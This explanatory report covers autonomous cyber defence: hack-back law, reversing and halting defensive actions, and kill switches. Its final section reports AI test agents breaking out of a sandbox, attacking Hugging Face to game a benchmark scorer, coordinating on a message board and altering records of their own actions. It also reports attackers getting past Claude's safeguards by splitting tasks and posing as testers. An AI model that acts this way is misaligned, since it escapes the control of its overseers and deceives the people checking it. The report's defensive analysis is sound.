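A company that cleaned the dentist's router on its own initiative would have no warrant. The law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) explains that American law has long barred this. Pressure to relax the ban grew in 2026. *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (Waterman, 2026) reported in July that a Senate committee had approved a pilot scheme for private hacking.

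The larger change came on 12 August, when President Trump signed the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). This memorandum sets up a programme in which vetted US companies may take part in spying on foreign criminal hacking groups and disrupting their systems, under federal control. The conditions are strict:

- Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, must review each operation and approve it in writing before anyone acts.
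- The departments may require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.
- A company that finds it has gone beyond the approved limits, for example by hitting a computer in the United States, must stop and report it immediately.
- The directors may not approve anything likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

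None of this gives an ordinary company under attack a right to strike back. It can pass what it knows to a participating company, which can then propose an operation. Mayer Brown's *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) casts doubt on whether even the participating companies will do the hacking, because the memorandum refers to operations "by personnel of their respective departments". The analysis also notes that the memorandum's legal basis is an old exception for law enforcement and intelligence agencies. The memorandum gave the directors 60 days to write procedures, which might settle who does what.

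The memorandum requires written approval for every operation, which rules out software that chooses its own targets, but the public text has no rule on autonomous software within an approved operation. Two other provisions look weak, given how attackers hide. The examples of mistakes that require a company to stop all involve Americans or computers in the United States, so a hijacked router in Lyon has less explicit protection than one in Ohio. Under the memorandum, a foreign group also counts as independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. If that presumption is wrong, an operation against the group may be a US attack on part of another state.

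Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 criminalises unauthorised access to a computer and, as a separate offence, unauthorised acts that impair one. It contains no exemption for victims who strike back. Japan's active cyber defence legislation of May 2025 gives new powers to the state rather than to companies. It lets the police, and in the gravest cases the Self-Defense Forces, enter and disable servers used in serious attacks. They normally need prior approval from an independent oversight body. The legislation takes effect in stages up to 2027.

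### What international law requires

Most of the relevant international law binds states, so it matters to a company mainly when the company acts on behalf of a state. Mayer Brown expects the conduct of companies in the US programme to count as the US government's conduct.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, argues that autonomy itself raises no new legal issue. The law treats the software as a tool, and its effects matter most. A state may run autonomous defences whose effects stay within its own territory, and may automatically block hostile traffic from abroad. Legal problems start when the software causes effects in another state, and three rules then apply.

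| Rule | What breaks it | Can an accident break it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Disputed, but most states include physical damage and undermining government functions | Yes |
| Non-intervention | Coercing a state over matters it is entitled to decide freely | No, it requires intent |
| Ban on the use of force | Effects comparable to those of physical force, such as destruction or injury | Yes |

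States disagree about when a cyber intrusion violates sovereignty, which is a practical problem for anyone writing autonomous defence software. France and Iran appear to treat any unauthorised entry into their systems as a violation. New Zealand does not treat every intrusion as one, and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break. The same automatic response could therefore be lawful against a server in one country and unlawful against a server in another, depending on whose view is right.

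A state can justify force as self-defence, but only against an armed attack. To show what this would demand of a machine, Haataja imagines Chaos, an AI system that defends one state's networks and can disrupt the computers attacking them. Before using force, Chaos would need to establish:

- attribution: that a particular state was responsible, both in fact and under the law
- armed attack: that the destruction, injury or death was serious enough to count as one
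- necessity: that neither blocking the traffic nor peaceful means such as negotiation would be enough
- proportionality: that its response was not excessive

Few cyberattacks come close to meeting the second condition, and stealing a payroll does not. Below that level, a state may still take countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to press another state to stop its own wrongdoing. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility prohibit force in countermeasures and require them to be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. Countermeasures must also target the responsible state, so attribution remains essential.

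### Should a machine make these judgements?

Speed is the obvious argument for letting an autonomous system act outside the defender's own network. Haataja quotes a former Australian attorney-general, George Brandis, who imagined a cyberattack launched "in a split second" that could kill many people, and no committee could meet in time to respond. A machine may also have to act where nobody can reach it. A NATO research group has designed, on paper, a software agent that defends a drone while enemy interference cuts its communications. People still keep control of an autonomous system because they set its goal and limits beforehand. Haataja accepts that, in principle, a system could act lawfully in self-defence if it had authority from its state and could make every assessment correctly.

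Some of these assessments are difficult to automate because they aren't purely technical. Deciding whether an incident amounts to an armed attack is partly political and depends on relations between the two states, and Haataja doubts that anyone can put this into code. Even the technical part requires the software to estimate physical harm from network data. Attribution is harder still, because the attacker is trying to mislead the software. A state that routes its attack through a rival's servers could cause the victim's software to retaliate against the rival. The state that deployed the software is responsible for unintended force even if the mistake was understandable.

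Software designed for one planned attack can avoid some of the harm to third parties. Stuxnet, reportedly made by the United States and Israel, damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It also spread to computers in other countries, but it caused no such damage there because its designers had written the destructive part to act only on the plant's particular equipment. The designers of a defence system can't prepare this way, because they don't know in advance who will attack or through whose machines.

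The argument that counterattacks must be automatic because attacks are fast is also weaker than it looks. Blocking traffic is fast and lawful, and the requirement of necessity means a state must consider such measures before using force. If the block works, a person has time to decide what else to do. In Haataja's example, a defence system finds another state's malware in the power grid. The malware could cause a blackout, but the system can delete it, so it would be very hard to argue that a forcible response was necessary. The drone is a good case for autonomy, but its agent mostly fights malware on the drone itself, which is part of the defender's own system. The case for an automatic counterattack depends on an attack that is catastrophic, correctly attributed and impossible to stop from inside the defender's network, all within seconds. Such an attack is conceivable, but it seems a poor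 basis for giving software the authority to counterattack.

### Two automated defences

The risk grows if both organisations automate their defence. Suppose the company's agent could strike back, and an intruder reached the payroll server through a hospital's server. The company's agent disrupts the hospital's server, and the hospital's agent detects this attack and disrupts the payroll server in return. Each agent then has accurate evidence of an attack by the other organisation, so the exchange can continue without further action by the intruder.

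Automated systems can drive each other to absurd results. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs on Amazon raised the price of a textbook about flies to more than $23 million because each set its price based on the other's. Nobody was hurt, and a person eventually noticed the error.

Haataja warns that automatic hack-backs between states could escalate a conflict "at machine speed", but describes this as a risk of systems that states might build, not as something that has happened. States would have strong reasons to keep such an exchange secret, so a lack of public reports would be only weak evidence that none had taken place.

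Defences that act only on their own networks can also react to each other, but the damage is smaller. If the company and the hospital each block the other's address, they lose a connection they may need, but the exchange stops because neither agent can do anything more to the other. Agents that can reach into each other's systems can keep counterattacking. A limit on the number of counterattacks would help, but each side can impose one only on its own software.

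## Reversing and halting defensive actions

Fully reversing a change to the network may not reverse all of its consequences. When a payroll clerk explains the script that led to her laptop being taken offline, an analyst can reconnect it within seconds. But if the bank's deadline for salary payments has passed in the meantime, reconnecting the laptop won't get the salaries paid on time.

Defenders have four ways to limit the lasting harm from a mistaken action:

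- Restoring a saved state, or rollback, returns a system to a recorded earlier version. A firewall might go back to its two o'clock configuration.
- Compensation makes up for an effect that nobody can erase. The company might pay its staff by emergency transfer and cover their overdraft charges.
- Expiry ends an action after a set time. A mistaken block on an address then lasts an hour, even if everyone forgets about it.
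- Limiting spread caps how many machines an action can reach before someone checks the result.

All of the methods for reversing or halting a defensive action have weaknesses. Restoring a firewall to an earlier state also deletes any correct rules that engineers have added since. Compensation happens only if somebody notices the harm. Expiry ends correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, so an intruder can wait for a block to end. Limiting how far an action spreads doesn't help the machines it has already reached.

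### What stays lost

The table ranks six common actions from easiest to hardest to undo. The times are rough and assume that someone has already noticed the mistake.

| Action | How to undo it | Time needed | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling (slowing traffic from a source) | Remove the limit | Seconds | Requests that failed or that customers abandoned |
| Ending a session | The user signs in again | About a minute | Unsaved work |
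| Isolating a machine | Reconnect it | Seconds to minutes | Transactions missed while it was offline |
| Revoking credentials | Issue new ones | Minutes for a person, perhaps days for a key that many programs use | Jobs that failed in the meantime |
| Patching | Uninstall the patch or restore a snapshot | Minutes to hours | Data written since the snapshot |
| Wiping a machine | Rebuild it from a backup | Hours to days | Everything since the last backup |

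Some actions also destroy evidence. A machine's memory may hold the only copy of an intruder's program, and a restart erases it, so a patch that needs a restart can deprive investigators of their best lead. Isolation leaves the memory intact, which is a good reason to isolate a machine before repairing it. Wiping the disk destroys the most evidence, possibly including files that would have shown that the alert was false.

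Experts disagree about whether isolating a machine counts as reversible. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026), a design for an AI-assisted security operations centre, classes ending a live session as reversible, but wiping data and disconnecting a machine as irreversible. Ghanem would let software isolate a production machine if the organisation had tested automatic restoration, and Microsoft's attack disruption already isolates devices without human approval. The disagreement is probably over what has to be reversed, since a connection can be restored in seconds but a missed payroll run can't. It also suggests that one label for each type of action is too coarse, because isolating a spare laptop is easier to reverse than throttling a stock exchange's order system.

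### The CrowdStrike outage

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a routine update to Windows computers running its Falcon sensor, which monitors each machine for attacks. The update contained new patterns for the sensor to look for, and it made the computers crash. CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

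CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 inputs listed in the definition of the new patterns and the 20 that the sensor supplied. Earlier updates had accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor had not had to read it. One of the July patterns required a particular value, so the sensor tried to read past the end of its list. The program that checked updates before release had approved this one because its checks were also based on 21 inputs.

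Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it, but it didn't repair the ones that had. Falcon loads while Windows is starting so that malware can't run first. Many affected machines therefore crashed at every restart before they could download the corrected file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) advised customers to restart them anyway, preferably while connected by network cable, because a wired machine gets online faster and might download the file before crashing.

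If that failed, someone had to repair the machine directly. Microsoft released a tool that could repair a computer from separate boot media, or in Windows' safe mode after an administrator signed in. Machines with encrypted disks could also need a recovery key. Customers with virtual machines in the cloud had easier options, such as restoring a snapshot from before 04:09.

CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July. By 29 July, about 99% as many of its Windows sensors were online as before the update. That figure includes sensors on machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines that had recovered may have been lower. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Grill CrowdStrike on IT Outage and Cybersecurity Gaps* reports 3,000 cancelled flights and 11,800 delayed ones, which repairing the machines could not undo.

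The correction failed to arrive because it depended on the machines that the mistake had broken. An autonomous defence system could easily block its own correction in the same way. If it isolates the server that checks staff logins, operators may be unable to sign in to the console they need to release the server. Microsoft's device isolation avoids one version of this problem by keeping the isolated device connected to Microsoft's security service.

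### Releasing changes in stages

Before the outage, CrowdStrike released new versions of the sensor in stages, starting with its own staff, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) shows that detection updates followed a faster route. The company released the July update based on its automatic checks, a stress test from March and the success of earlier updates.

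CrowdStrike now releases detection updates in rings, which are successively larger groups of machines. After initial tests, an update goes to one ring, and the company collects telemetry on its effects before moving it to the next ring or rolling it back. Meyers told Congress that this lets the company reverse a change before it reaches more customers (*Testimony of Adam Meyers*, 2024). If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines, the July 2024 update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

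Staging would not have helped those 85,000. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes a change that might have helped them. The sensor now detects repeated crashes and automatically puts the machine into safe mode. The company has also built a toolkit for repairing machines through a separate route. Customers can set different update schedules for test systems, workstations and critical infrastructure, or keep a machine on one version of the detection content. This is the company's own account, and it gives no figures on how often self-recovery has worked.

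Staged release of security products delays protection against new attacks, and the last ring waits longest. It also catches only faults that appear during the wait between rings. The July fault would have shown up almost at once, but a rule that wrongly flags a year-end accounting program as malware could pass through every ring in the summer.

A defence agent can stage its own actions in the same way. If forty laptops look infected, it could isolate two, check that nothing important has stopped, and then isolate the rest. This makes sense against a slow intruder, but during a ransomware attack the delay could do more harm than the mistakes it prevents.

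### Undoing several steps

Containment often takes several steps, and a system may have to undo the completed steps before finishing the rest. Database researchers have dealt with a similar problem. A database operation that lasts for hours can hold on to data that shorter operations need. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long operation into a series of short transactions, called a saga. Each transaction takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other work can continue in between. Each also has a compensating transaction that makes up for its effects.

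Write T1, T2 and so on for the steps, and C1, C2 and so on for their compensations. A saga of five steps either completes all of them or, if it fails after the third, runs

T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

Tacnode's *What Is Saga Pattern?* explains that the compensations run in reverse order. Suppose a defence agent opens a backup route to the payroll server and then closes the main one. If the agent undid these steps in their original order, it would close the backup while the main route was still shut, leaving the server with neither route.

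Compensation suits a busy network better than restoring a snapshot because it removes the agent's firewall rule and leaves the engineer's in place. However, others can see the intermediate steps and react to them. Before the first agent reverses its decision about the clerk's laptop, a second agent may have blocked her home internet address because the laptop seemed compromised. The first agent's list of actions doesn't include that block, so compensation won't remove it.

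*SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol for AI agents, records which steps depend on which. If a step fails, the system finds the later steps that relied on it and rolls back or replans only those. It also logs each action as incomplete until the action finishes, so the log shows which actions a crash interrupted.

### Who writes the undo step

Compensation requires a reverse action for every action. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an early system for running actions that language models propose, can look up the reverse of a request to an online service in a table. If the table has no entry, the model writes the reverse request, and GoEX records whether it worked. The idea is that the model may be "wrong at most once", which seems tolerable for a chat message but not for a company's firewall. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and limit the model to the actions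 in it.

GoEX can make database changes reversible in two ways. In the first, the model writes a reverse operation, which GoEX tests on a small mock database. The same model also creates the mock database, so one misunderstanding could make both the operation and its test wrong. In the second, GoEX leaves the change uncommitted until the user accepts it. This guarantees a clean reversal but may keep other users waiting, a problem sagas were designed to avoid.

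Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits the possible damage, for example by letting the model read emails but not send them.

Patil and colleagues argue mainly that people can often judge a result more easily than a proposed action. This is plausible for cyber defence, since a responder may miss the danger in a command but will notice that payroll has stopped. Judging results works only if the harm is still small or reversible when someone notices it. The paper has no quantitative evaluation, so it's best read as an early statement of the design.

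### Undoing a repair and trying again

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, measured what undo adds. STRATUS repairs faults in cloud services, such as a wrong setting or a crashed program, and doesn't deal with intruders. One AI agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third attempts the repair, and a fourth undoes the repair if it fails. The system scores the state of the service as

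severity = w1 × alerts + w2 × broken service guarantees + w3 × unhealthy machines

where the weights w1, w2 and w3 are positive. A complete crash counts as infinite severity. Each repair then has three stages:

1. STRATUS records the current state.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands, while no other agent may change anything.
3. If severity is no higher than at the start, STRATUS keeps the result. Otherwise it reverses the commands, beginning with the last.

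In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises severity from 12 to 18 and then lowers it to 9, so STRATUS keeps the change. In another, installing a bad version of a program raises severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, and the undo agent returns it to 15. Every repair therefore either leaves severity no higher than before or is undone. By induction, severity between repairs never exceeds its level when STRATUS first detected the fault. Chen and colleagues call this property "transactional no-regression".

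The proof assumes that undo always restores the recorded state exactly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing commands that can't be reversed or changing them so that they can be. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues accept that perfect undo is still difficult in practice, particularly when an action affects outside systems. The proof also assumes that undo works after a total crash, which it did not in the CrowdStrike outage. The proof covers only the state between repairs, so customers may still suffer while severity is at 30.

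Chen and colleagues tested the value of undo on 13 repair problems from a benchmark called AIOpsLab, using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 | 73 seconds |
| Repeated attempts without undo | 3 of 13 | 1,222 seconds |
| Repeated attempts with undo | 9 of 13 | 812 seconds |

The best competing agent solved six. This is good evidence that failed repairs make later ones harder, though 13 problems is a small sample. A current model would probably get more repairs right the first time and so gain less from undo.

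On a second benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems (50%), compared with a 9.2% success rate for the benchmark's own agent. But it solved eight of those nine by restarting the failed components, which worked because the artificial faults disappeared on restart. Chen and colleagues point out that restarting may not work for real faults such as wrong settings.

Applying the method to security would also require a different measure of severity. Isolating a laptop makes one more machine unavailable, so STRATUS might score a correct containment as a failure and undo it, which would let the intruder back in. The new score would have to include the intruder's access, which defenders often can't measure reliably.

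### Rollback on a live network

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes AI agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. Malik works on networking for Microsoft Azure. Before acting, the system estimates which services and customers a failed action would harm. It also checks whether enough spare equipment is available and whether other work in progress could make the damage worse. If the possible damage exceeds a limit, a person decides whether to proceed.

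Otherwise, the system saves the device's configuration before making the change. A separate agent then checks the result for a set period. If the checks fail or the network's health drops too far, the system restores the saved configuration without human approval.

Malik reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories. They took unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers. Automatic rollbacks followed "a small percentage" of attempts, and all finished in time. Without the number of rollbacks, it's hard to judge how reliable they are, because ten successes out of ten would be much weaker evidence than 10,000 out of 10,000.

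Outside checks are often missing in this field. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers AI agents for cloud operations, found that every report of production use came from the operator that built the agent.

### Leaving irreversible steps to people

Vallabhaneni and colleagues use reversibility to decide which actions their system, SENTINEL-RL, may take without human approval. It runs lookups automatically and carries out reversible containment once a second AI agent has checked the evidence, but an analyst must approve irreversible steps. For every action it proposes, the system must also write a reversal script and attach it to the incident ticket, so that an analyst can run it with one click. Before any containment, it tests the action on a simulated copy of the network to avoid mistakes such as isolating the only DNS server.

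This division of labour is sensible, but the paper describes it inconsistently. The architecture description requires human approval for every change to the infrastructure, while a later section allows reversible changes to go ahead automatically. Providing a reversal script for every action is also impossible, because no script can recover wiped data that nobody backed up.

The measurements mostly concern detection and speed. On eight days of recorded network activity that the system hadn't trained on, 91% of the events it flagged were real attacks, and it found 87% of the attacks. The median time from first warning to written recommendation was 6.3 seconds. The abstract describes this as a full cycle that includes human approval, but the list of timed stages has no approval step. The trained part of the system chooses among four kinds of lookup and a final verdict, none of which changes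 the network. Vallabhaneni and colleagues present reversibility as part of the design but report no tests of the reversal scripts.

### Stopping the system

If a company's agent starts isolating every laptop in the finance department, operators need to be able to stop it and undo what it has done.

The on-call responder should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a long delay while seeking permission. Restarting the agent can require more authority, since by then there is time to find out what went wrong.

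An agent needs more than one stop mechanism, because a stop command works only if the agent's software still responds. Revoking the agent's credentials works even if the software doesn't respond, although a token the agent already holds may stay valid for a few more minutes. The management server can also refuse all orders from agents, including any still in the queue.

These routes may be less independent than they look. If all of them require the company's normal login service and the agent has just disabled the administrators' accounts, none will work. At least one route needs a login separate from that service, or a switch that someone can physically reach.

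SENTINEL-RL has a kill switch that returns the whole system to basic rule-based logging in under a minute. An agent that isolated one machine a second could isolate nearly sixty in that time, so a limit on the rate of actions is still necessary. In the version that Vallabhaneni and colleagues tested, all the main components ran on one computer. If the switch depends on that computer too, it could fail along with the system it is supposed to stop.

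Malik's system can also stop automatically. If too many repairs of one kind fail, it reduces the agents' authority to make them. If failures rise across all kinds of repair, the whole system can switch to advisory mode, in which agents only suggest actions.

The organisation also has to decide in advance what happens to actions already in force when someone halts the agent. If the agent renews a one-hour block every hour, halting the agent lets the block lapse, and an intruder may return. A permanent block stays in place even if it was a mistake. Halting the agent in the middle of a sequence can be worse than either, for example if it has closed the main route to payroll and not yet opened the backup. Each sequence needs a rule on whether the agent should finish, reverse or freeze it when halted.

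### Restricted modes in industrial plants

Disconnecting everything in an office is expensive but rarely dangerous, whereas in a chemical plant the reaction continues after the network goes down. If a defence system cuts the link between the controllers and the control room, operators may be unable to see a rising temperature or open a cooling valve. Shutting down the process isn't always a safe alternative, because a rushed shutdown can damage equipment or release material. A restart may also take days.

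A restricted mode blocks the functions an intruder most needs while preserving those that operators rely on. The plant might cut off remote access and refuse changes to the controllers' programs, while the control room keeps its readings and normal controls. The defence system should have no access to the separate safety equipment that shuts the process down if pressure or temperature goes too high. An intruder who is already inside can do more in restricted mode than after a full disconnection. Restricted mode is often still the less risky choice, but it may not be if the intruder already controls the operators' screens and can show them false readings.

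The same reasoning applies to halting the defence system itself. If it switches off, the plant loses its monitoring during what may be an attack. An advisory mode like Malik's keeps the monitoring and removes only the power to act, although Malik's system runs a cloud network and the paper reports no tests in a plant. Engineers who know the process have to define the restricted mode beforehand, because the safe position of a valve depends on what is flowing through it.

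### Can attackers exploit easy reversal?

One objection to reversible defences is that attackers can turn them to their own ends, either by triggering them or by undoing them.

Making isolation easy to reverse can make it easier for an attacker to trigger. Isolating a machine by mistake does less harm if it can be quickly reconnected, so the system will act without asking on weaker evidence, which is easier to fake. An attacker could get the payroll server isolated, wait for someone to reconnect it, and do it again. Each interruption might last only five minutes, but twenty in one day would seriously disrupt work.

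The system therefore has to count its reversals. After it mistakenly isolates the same server a second time, it could stop acting on that kind of evidence and call a responder. An attacker might exploit this by staging two false alarms so that the real attack gets a slower response. For a critical server, that risk is probably still better than letting outsiders switch it off at will.

Undoing a defence usually takes more access, but an attacker has several ways to do it. They can steal the login of someone allowed to release machines, or wait for a block to expire. If the system automatically rolls back a new firewall rule whenever the network's health drops, an attacker can trigger the rollback by flooding the network just after the rule appears. An attacker could also cause enough failed repairs to push a system like Malik's into advisory mode.

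Attackers can also use rollback itself to cause harm. One of the harmful repairs in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment was a return to a software version with known flaws. Attackers can also deceive the people carrying out a recovery. CrowdStrike warned that, within days of the July 2024 outage, criminals were distributing fake recovery manuals and fake sensor updates that contained malware.

These attacks are a better reason to protect reversal than to avoid it, because an attacker who can trigger an irreversible defence does far more damage than one who can trigger a reversible one. A release order needs the same authentication as an isolation order, and the agent that isolated a machine shouldn't be able to release it based on text that an outsider could have written. Before a block expires, the system can check whether the reason for it still holds. It can also refuse to restore any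 version that the organisation has marked as unsafe.

How strict the checks before release should be depends on the machine. For the clerk's laptop, a phone call to a number already on file and one responder's approval may be enough, since a slow release would bring back the payday problem. For a server that controls everyone's logins, it's worth requiring two people to approve the release, even if that keeps the server offline for another 15 minutes.

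## Defending against attackers that are AI agents

The intruder on the finance laptop may be an AI agent. Agents have carried out most of the steps in some real intrusions since at least 2025, and the laptop's logs may look much the same whether a criminal typed each command or let an agent choose them. The difference still matters because it determines who can stop the attack.

- A person may use AI tools, for example to write a phishing email, but carry out the attack personally. The attack stops when the person does.
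- A person may launch an agent and leave it to run. The agent can carry on while its owner is asleep or under arrest.
- An agent may attack although nobody told it to. Its operator gave it some other task and could probably stop it at once, but may not know that it is attacking anyone.

### Control incidents

The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call an uninstructed attack of this kind an "SI control incident". They define it as an agent breaking its operator's stated or implied limits when neither the operator nor an adversary told it to.

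An agent obeying planted text is not a control incident, because the agencies count prompt injection as an instruction. They treat a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour deliberately built into a model, the same way. In a control incident, the agent itself causes the problem, so the operator has to change the agent or its controls. If an adversary planted the instruction, the operator also has to find out how it got in, or the adversary can try again.

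If a company's own defence agent deletes a week of logs, it may have been following instructions in text from an outsider, which would make the deletion an attack on the company. It may instead have deleted them because they were slowing down its searches, which would be a control incident. The gap in the logs looks the same in both cases, so investigators need a separate record of what the agent read before it acted.

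The agencies' ten voluntary practices range from preparation to public reporting. Operators should expect agents to often find and exploit misconfigurations. They should let agents communicate only through intended channels and route any network traffic through a monitored gateway, preferably one that allows only listed destinations. A written policy should set out the response to each foreseeable scenario, with software ready to enforce it. Operators should also define and score near misses. If a defence agent tried to isolate a server without permission and the enforcement point blocked the attempt, that would probably count as a near miss.

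### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude models against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the move from reconnaissance to a break-in, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. The attackers required human approval only at the critical points, much as a cautious defender would.

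Anthropic bases its estimate of 80 to 90% on the campaign's activity patterns. At its peak, Claude carried out several operations per second, which is good evidence that nobody was typing each command. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which suggests that it was analysing stolen files itself rather than explaining them to a person. Neither observation yields a percentage, so the estimate is rough. The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the technical data needed to confirm its account.

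The attackers got round Claude's safety training by splitting the attack into tasks that looked harmless one at a time, and by saying that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. Claude accepted that claim without proof, which was a failure of authentication on the model's side. The attackers were using Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could ban their accounts, which it did over ten days as it identified them. A model provider can't cut off an attacker who runs an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) on their own computers.

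### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an AI agent system had broken into part of its live infrastructure. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began with a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. It reached a limited set of internal datasets, but the company found no sign of tampering with public models.

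Hugging Face judged that the attacker was autonomous from its many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived computing environments, but didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was operating them but didn't know this either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked for its credentials to be cancelled and learned that they already had been.

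On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that models it was testing, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability on the ExploitGym benchmark. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in third-party software.

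Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research read about 1,300 agent transcripts and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents could already manufacture answers, and they aimed to make the scorer accept those answers as legitimate. OpenAI had initially explained the attack as an attempt to get the benchmark's answers. About 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. Some also altered the records of their own actions.

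The evidence of autonomy is much stronger here than for the 2025 campaign, because outsiders read what the agents wrote as they worked. The agents' motive is less certain than their actions, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what caused its actions.

Hugging Face observed the attack better than OpenAI did. Its AI triage connected the signals that exposed the break-in, and its analysis agents reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. OpenAI's monitoring didn't alert the researchers running the test, and the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. The agencies now recommend that operators provide a channel for outsiders to report an agent's behaviour. Such a channel would have been of little use to Hugging Face at first, because it didn't know who the operator was.

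Hugging Face's responders first tried to analyse the logs with commercial models hosted by other companies, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model running on Hugging Face's own machines, which also kept the exposed credentials in-house. A defence agent that relies on a hosted model could therefore lose the ability to analyse an attack partway through it. Organisations can test for this beforehand by giving the model logs from an old incident.

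On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that models it was testing had also hacked outside companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic is second major AI company to reveal its systems hacked other* (2026) reports three intrusions earlier in the year, all undetected at the time. The Record explains that these models reached the internet through a path left open by accident, rather than by breaking out, and mistook real companies for part of the exercise.

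Whether that was "uninstructed" is debatable, because Anthropic had told the models to hack, though not to hack those companies. The agencies' definition covers implied limits as well as stated ones. Attacking only the test systems was an obvious implied limit, so on that reading these were control incidents too.

### Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security startup founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, targeted Anthropic. Cathedral said the agents found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through ordinary third-party software for sales, personnel and IT, and reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages. Cathedral was working under a programme that lets outside researchers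 test Anthropic's systems and report what they find.

Anthropic confirmed the access but disputed its importance. It said the agents never reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model). Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and staff cut off the access that day. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) also reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before it turned to the business tools. The 12 hours may therefore leave out much unsuccessful work.

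The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic accused Cathedral of breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to the absolute minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and thought the problem was serious. He thought that every company struggles with the risks of connected outside software, but that Anthropic could have managed them better.

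Cathedral's account is weak evidence about autonomy because "AI agents" could mean software that worked alone for 12 hours or software that a skilled team steered throughout, and the public accounts don't show which. Cathedral's account is better evidence about where a well-defended company is exposed. Anthropic disabled the affected products until their suppliers confirmed a fix, which was sensible containment because Anthropic could turn them back on afterwards.

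### CISA's alert

On 30 November 2026, CISA warned that attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, its term for attack software in which AI agents automate stages of an intrusion. The agency had already responded to many incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure.

The alert shows that attackers now commonly use AI agents, which a few famous cases could not show. It doesn't show that these attacks ran without people, because the definition requires only that agents automate some stages.

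CISA says that these frameworks let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Most of its advice is therefore familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet, patching promptly, limiting permissions and dividing the network into segments. It also advises defenders to look for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic, and to keep logs on a separate platform protected from tampering.

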